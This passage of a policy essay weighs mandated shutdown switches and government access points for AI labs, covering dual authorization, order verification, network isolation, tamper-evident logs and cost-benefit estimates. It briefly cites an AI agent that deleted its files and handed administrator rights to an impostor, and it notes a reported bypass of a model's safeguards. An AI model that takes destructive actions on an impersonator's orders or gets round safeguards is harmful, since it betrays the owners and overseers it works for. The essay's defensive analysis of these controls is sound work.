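The bill might also lead to a continuous feed later. Within 360 days of its passage, the secretary would have to send Congress a plan with proposals for "automated and continuous monitoring" of AI hardware, computing resources and cloud services. Labs would not have to connect anything unless a further law or rule required it.

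The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the bill does not require the department to return or destroy the materials it collected. CISA likewise still had its files on the chemical plants after the program that collected them ended.

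## Designing an access point and judging whether it is worth having

An access point usually stays in place for years, so even a small yearly chance of a break-in adds up. Suppose, as an invented figure, that an intruder has a 2 percent chance of getting into one site in any given year. If p is the yearly chance and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one break-in over n years is

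1 − (1 − p)^n

For one site over ten years, that comes to 18.3 percent. The chance also grows with the number of sites, as it does with the number of offices that receive incident reports. If a law made nine companies build such a system, the chance of at least one break-in would be 16.6 percent in the first year and about 84 percent over ten years.

Designers can make a break-in less likely or limit what an intruder gains from one. Most of the methods are old, and security standards already describe them.

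### Two approvals instead of one

One administrator account at a US carrier gave Salt Typhoon access to more than 100,000 routers. A system can be harder to abuse if it refuses a dangerous command until two people have approved it. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalog of safeguards for US government computer systems, calls this dual authorization and suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written with help from frontier labs, calls for dual authorization for sensitive operations on model weights and recommends enforcing it technically, for example by giving each person only part of a cryptographic key. A written rule alone would not stop an intruder who had one employee's login.

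If an intruder has a 2 percent chance of compromising each approver, and the two are independent, the chance of compromising both is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 percent. But two employees of one company may use the same login system and the same model of laptop. Suppose a tenth of failures are shared, so that whatever compromises one approver also compromises the other. The chance is then

0.1 × 0.02 + (0.9 × 0.02)^2 ≈ 0.0023

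or about 0.23 percent, nearly six times as high. Most of that comes from the shared failures, so a third approver on the same login system would lower it only to about 0.20 percent.

Making the approvers different from each other helps more. Thiergart and colleagues apply this principle to equipment, requiring two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between secure sites, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small circuits in each AI chip, each checking for a valid license. Some would use different cryptography from the rest, so that no single flaw could unlock the whole chip. For a shutdown order, one approver could work at the agency and the other at the lab, on separate equipment.

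Requiring a second approval can cause delay. If each approver is unreachable 5 percent of the time (again an invented figure), a system that needs both will be stuck almost 10 percent of the time. Letting any two of three people approve would cut that to 0.7 percent, but would raise the chance of compromise from 0.04 to 0.12 percent, even if all three were independent. NIST warns about delay where public safety requires an immediate response, and describes an "audited override" that lets designated people bypass a control in an emergency and records that they did so. An intruder would look for the override, so it should permit only actions that are easy to undo, such as pausing a model for an hour.

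### Checking that an order is genuine

An agency can sign its orders digitally, and a new random number in each order would stop an intruder from reusing an old order. A chip's location check uses a new random number for the same reason. In Petrie's design, the chip generates the number and accepts only a license signed for that number. A lab could likewise send the agency a new number and wait for a signed reply containing that number, the name of the model and the action required.

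A valid signature shows that someone used the agency's key, but that person could be a thief, or an official with no power to give the order. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) argues that whoever receives a stop command must verify both the sender's identity and the sender's authority to require that specific step. Each additional person who can order a stop is another person an intruder can impersonate. Perez cites a documented case in which an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges to a stranger who had only changed their display name to the owner's.

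People are easy to fool too, especially when they are in a hurry. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) warned that criminals were using hijacked government email accounts to demand customers' data. Some wrote that a person would suffer greatly or die unless the company answered immediately. PayPal refused one fake request, although it contained a case number and a legal code.

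If a request looks suspicious, the FBI recommends contacting the sender and the authority that supposedly issued it. A good forgery will not look suspicious, so a lab should verify every shutdown order by calling back on a number it already has.

The second route may fail during the emergency if an attack or a power cut takes down the phones. NIST recommends setting up alternate communication paths and naming substitute decision makers in advance. The agency and the lab would also have to agree on what to do if every route failed. A lab can usually wait before handing over data. If the order is to stop a dangerous model, briefly pausing the model may be safer than leaving it running while the lab waits, provided that customers such as hospitals have a fallback.

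### Leaving the last step to company staff

If a lab's own staff carry out every shutdown, as CALEA requires of carriers' staff for wiretaps, an intruder at the agency can send orders but not execute them. Staff can also question a genuine order. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the June 2026 order. That is enough time to make a phone call, and perhaps to point out that an order names the wrong model.

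This protection disappears if anyone with an employee's password can operate the shutdown control from any computer. The lab could require the employee to be physically present, for instance by keeping the control in a locked room and requiring a hardware key. A remote intruder would then need an accomplice on site.

Boredom is harder to prevent, because a genuine shutdown order might arrive only once in several years. Perez discusses research which found that people become less vigilant when they supervise a process that rarely needs them. An employee who has only seen genuine orders may also start to treat approval as a formality. Regular drills that include forged orders would help and would show how long a real shutdown takes.

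### Keeping the control off the ordinary network

In the cases the FBI described, Salt Typhoon moved from other parts of a carrier's network to the wiretap system. CISA's *Enhanced Visibility and Hardening Guidance for Communications Infrastructure* (2024) calls for carriers to have a separate management network, which would make that movement harder. The guidance adds that this network should not let one managed device connect to another, because an intruder who took over one router could otherwise use it to reach the rest. NIST considers separation enforced by hardware stronger than separation enforced by software.

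Thiergart and colleagues go much further for the most capable models. Their network has no outside connection, and the weights sit in smaller enclaves within it. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. At one megabit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about three months to copy out. If no software could change the limit, it would slow even an intruder with full administrator rights. It would also slow the lab's own work, and they concede that it might make training a model across several sites infeasible.

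Nobody can completely isolate a control that outsiders have to use. An employee could receive an order on an ordinary computer, then walk to an isolated console to carry it out. A wiretap or monitoring feed is harder to isolate because it has to send data out all the time. Hardware that passes data in only one direction would let a lab send reports to an evaluator or agency without accepting commands in return, but it would not protect the data once it had arrived.

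### Logs that the operator cannot rewrite

Salt Typhoon deleted logs at the carriers, and the intruders in Athens could switch logging off. To protect logs, NIST recommends writing them to discs or other media that cannot be overwritten, keeping them on a physically separate system, and requiring two people to approve any deletion. CISA told carriers to store copies off-site.

Cryptography can expose changes as well. In a common design, the computer calculates a hash for each log entry from the entry itself and the hash before it. If e_i is the i-th entry and H is the hash function, then

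h_i = H(e_i, h_{i−1})

Changing an old entry changes every later hash. An auditor who wrote down last week's final hash can recalculate it from the log, and will get a different result if anyone has since altered the entries it covers. The auditor has to keep that hash somewhere the operator cannot reach, because an intruder who could replace it could rewrite the log without detection.

*Accountable Wiretapping*, by Bates, Butler and colleagues, describes a log of this general kind for CALEA wiretaps. A device at the output of the existing equipment would make an encrypted record of each wiretap event, so auditors could check totals and compliance without seeing everything in the records. The researchers tested the system on telephone data from a large university and estimated that three ordinary PCs could handle the logging for every wiretap then running in the United States, so cost is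 a poor reason not to build one. The paper also points out that existing systems often assume the operators are trustworthy, which is unsafe when an intruder may be using an operator's account. *VAMS* (2018) describes a similar log for police requests for phone records, which would let auditors confirm that nobody had tampered with the entries and that published statistics were accurate.

A log misses any access that bypasses it. The intruders in Athens sent copied calls to their own phones, so a recorder on the official output might have captured nothing. One remedy is to require a log entry before data can be decrypted. *Automatic Verification of Transparency Protocols* (2023) analyzes a scheme of this kind, called transparent decryption, in which several trustees hold shares of a decryption key and use them only if the request appears in a log. If any three of five trustees can decrypt,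 an intruder who skips the log has to compromise three of them or persuade them to break the rules. This suits stored data and encrypted recordings but would do little in a network like Vodafone's, where the switch handles calls unencrypted.

### Small stores of data and short permissions

No safeguard keeps every intruder out, so the amount of data behind it matters. NIST makes this point about sensors such as cameras and GPS receivers. Rules on how an organization may use data can fail later, but only for data it has collected. A chip-tracking office that only needs to know whether a chip has left Malaysia could store the country and discard the more precise location. But the office could not later tell an investigator which building the chip had been in.

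An agency should keep the log of who used an access point longer than the search results, perhaps years for the log and a few months for the results. Vodafone's switches kept their transaction logs for five days, which left investigators without evidence they needed. If the log names the target of a search, it is sensitive too, so the agency should encrypt it and let auditors open it only when they have a reason.

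Permissions, like data, can be set to expire. The FBI recommends giving administrators elevated powers only when they need them and removing those powers automatically afterward. CISA recommends short login sessions, and says companies should use local emergency accounts only in emergencies and change the password after each use. A stolen password would then often be useless, or the intruder would have to request access and leave a trace. But an intruder already inside during a legitimate session could act before it ended.

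An expiry date also limits the harm from a mistaken order. Perez proposes that an emergency order state its reasons, lapse after a short period unless the agency shows again that it is necessary, and specify what would allow the system to restart. H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, sets no time limit and no conditions for restarting. Under Perez's rule, the Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic would have lapsed at the deadline unless the department justified it again.

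Expiry can cause harm when it stops something from working, as with a chip that shuts down unless somebody renews its license. Petrie warns that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing key could disable the chips permanently, and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. But each backup is another copy that a thief might steal. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage from theft.

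### Testing by outsiders

Blaze, an outsider, found the flaw in the Clipper chip only because the NSA let him examine it. An access point's designers tend to test whether it does what they intended, while an outsider can try things they did not think of. Because a forged order may be easier to produce than a forged digital signature, the tests should cover staff and procedures as well as software.

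Testing cannot prove that no flaw remains. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private groups and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before release, and that none had found a way around them that worked broadly. The June order, which followed a reported bypass, came three days after the release. According to Anthropic, the demonstration it reviewed found only a few minor software flaws that were already known, so the testers may not have missed much. Even a clean test becomes outdated, though, when the system or the attackers' tools change.

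Research on testing emergency controls for AI is at an early stage. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for ways to respond to incidents and report them quickly "without introducing new vulnerabilities." It also identifies a significant challenge in checking emergency mechanisms against human error and exploitation by increasingly capable AI systems. The carriers' wiretap rules were not designed for the threat of an AI system that could write a convincing forged order.

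### Weighing the benefit against the losses

A well-designed access point can still be a bad idea. It is worth having only if

added benefit > expected loss from intrusion + expected loss from wrongful use

An expected loss is the chance of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Wrongful use means someone with legitimate control of the access point uses it by mistake or for a bad purpose. It needs its own term because keeping out every hacker would not prevent it.

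A shutdown switch can illustrate the calculation, using invented figures. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year of an AI disaster that would cost $100 billion, and the switch would stop it half the time. The expected benefit is 0.01 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $0.5 billion a year. Suppose also that each year there is a 2 percent chance that an intruder takes over the switch and causes $10 billion in damage, an expected loss of $0.2 billion. A 1 percent chance of wrongful use costing $5 billion adds $0.05 billion. The net benefit is $0.25 billion a year, before the cost of building and running the switch. If the chance of intrusion rose above 4.5 percent, the switch would do more harm than good.

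The result is also sensitive to the other figures. The table changes one assumption at a time and gives amounts in billions of dollars a year.

| Invented assumption | Added benefit | Expected loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures above | 0.50 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| Chance of intrusion is 4.5% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Lab could already stop the disaster 40% of the time | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Chance of the disaster is 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.20 |
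| Chance of the disaster is 5% | 2.50 | 0.25 | +2.25 |

Assuming that the switch works half the time may be too optimistic. Perez points out that stopping a model does not recall the instructions it has already issued, and that a program using the model may keep running on another company's server. Somebody also has to use the switch. Perez describes a man who was caught in an escalator at a subway station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

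### Counting only what the access point adds

The third row of the table shows why the comparison has to start from what the lab can already do. If a lab could stop the disaster 40 percent of the time with its existing controls, and a mandated switch raised that to 50 percent, the mandate's benefit is only the extra 10 percentage points. Counting all 50 as its benefit would make almost any switch look worthwhile.

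Labs can already do a good deal, as Anthropic's response to the June order showed. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down AI confined to data centers as relatively straightforward technically. An operator can also cut power to the whole building, though *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that this would harm anyone else whose important computing happens there. A mandate could still add, for example, a way to stop one model without stopping everything around it, or a legal power to overrule a company that refused.

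Perez used two language models to classify about 1,400 reported AI incidents, kept 1,213 for analysis, and found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80 percent of those. Where a stop had been possible, cases involving physical harm or AI agents mostly lacked the technical means, while cases of informational, economic or social harm mostly lacked legal authority. A requirement to build a switch would therefore add more for agents than for chatbots, where a power to give orders might be enough. But reported incidents are a weak guide to a rare disaster at a frontier lab.

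The same subtraction applies to the losses. If an intruder already had a 1 percent chance of taking over the lab's own shutdown controls and doing the same damage, a mandate that raised the chance to 2 percent would be responsible for only half of the $0.2 billion. The total expected loss would then be $0.15 billion, still more than the $0.1 billion benefit in the third row. But if a law created a second copy of a model's weights at an agency, the entire risk of theft from that agency would count against the law.

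### Why the estimates are weak

Nobody has observed enough AI disasters or attacks on shutdown switches to measure how often they happen. A record without break-ins is only limited evidence that a site is secure. A site with a 4.5 percent yearly chance of a break-in, the break-even figure in the example, would still have a 63 percent chance of going ten years without one. Ruling out a yearly chance that high with 95 percent confidence would take about 65 years without a break-in, and no AI control will stay the same for that long. Break-ins can also go unnoticed, so a site with none on record may still have had one.

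The chance of the disaster is even less certain. Reasonable people could put it at 0.1 percent or at 5 percent, and better security engineering cannot settle that disagreement. The table shows that the switch is a clear mistake at 0.1 percent but well worth having at 5 percent.

Determined states choose their targets, so treating each year as an independent 2 percent chance of intrusion doesn't suit them, though it might be tolerable for criminals who attack whatever is easiest. Thiergart and colleagues design against an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and the help of a state's infrastructure. Such an attacker can keep trying after a failure and can target both approvers at once. It will also try harder as the target becomes more valuable, so the chance of intrusion may rise with the damage an intruder could do. Thiergart and colleagues doubt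 that private companies can vet their own staff well enough against this threat, and ask whether governments would have to help.

A state might also keep its access secret until a crisis, when an outage would do the most harm and the defenders would most need the switch. Multiplying an average chance by an average loss would not account for this timing.

The rule can still guide a design when its inputs are uncertain. Suppose a switch could only pause a model for a day, and staff had to meet in person before anyone could pause it again. If these limits cut the loss from an intrusion from $10 billion to $2 billion, and the switch still stopped the disaster half the time, it would be worth having until the chance of intrusion passed 22.5 percent, so legislators would not need to know whether that chance was 2 percent or 10.
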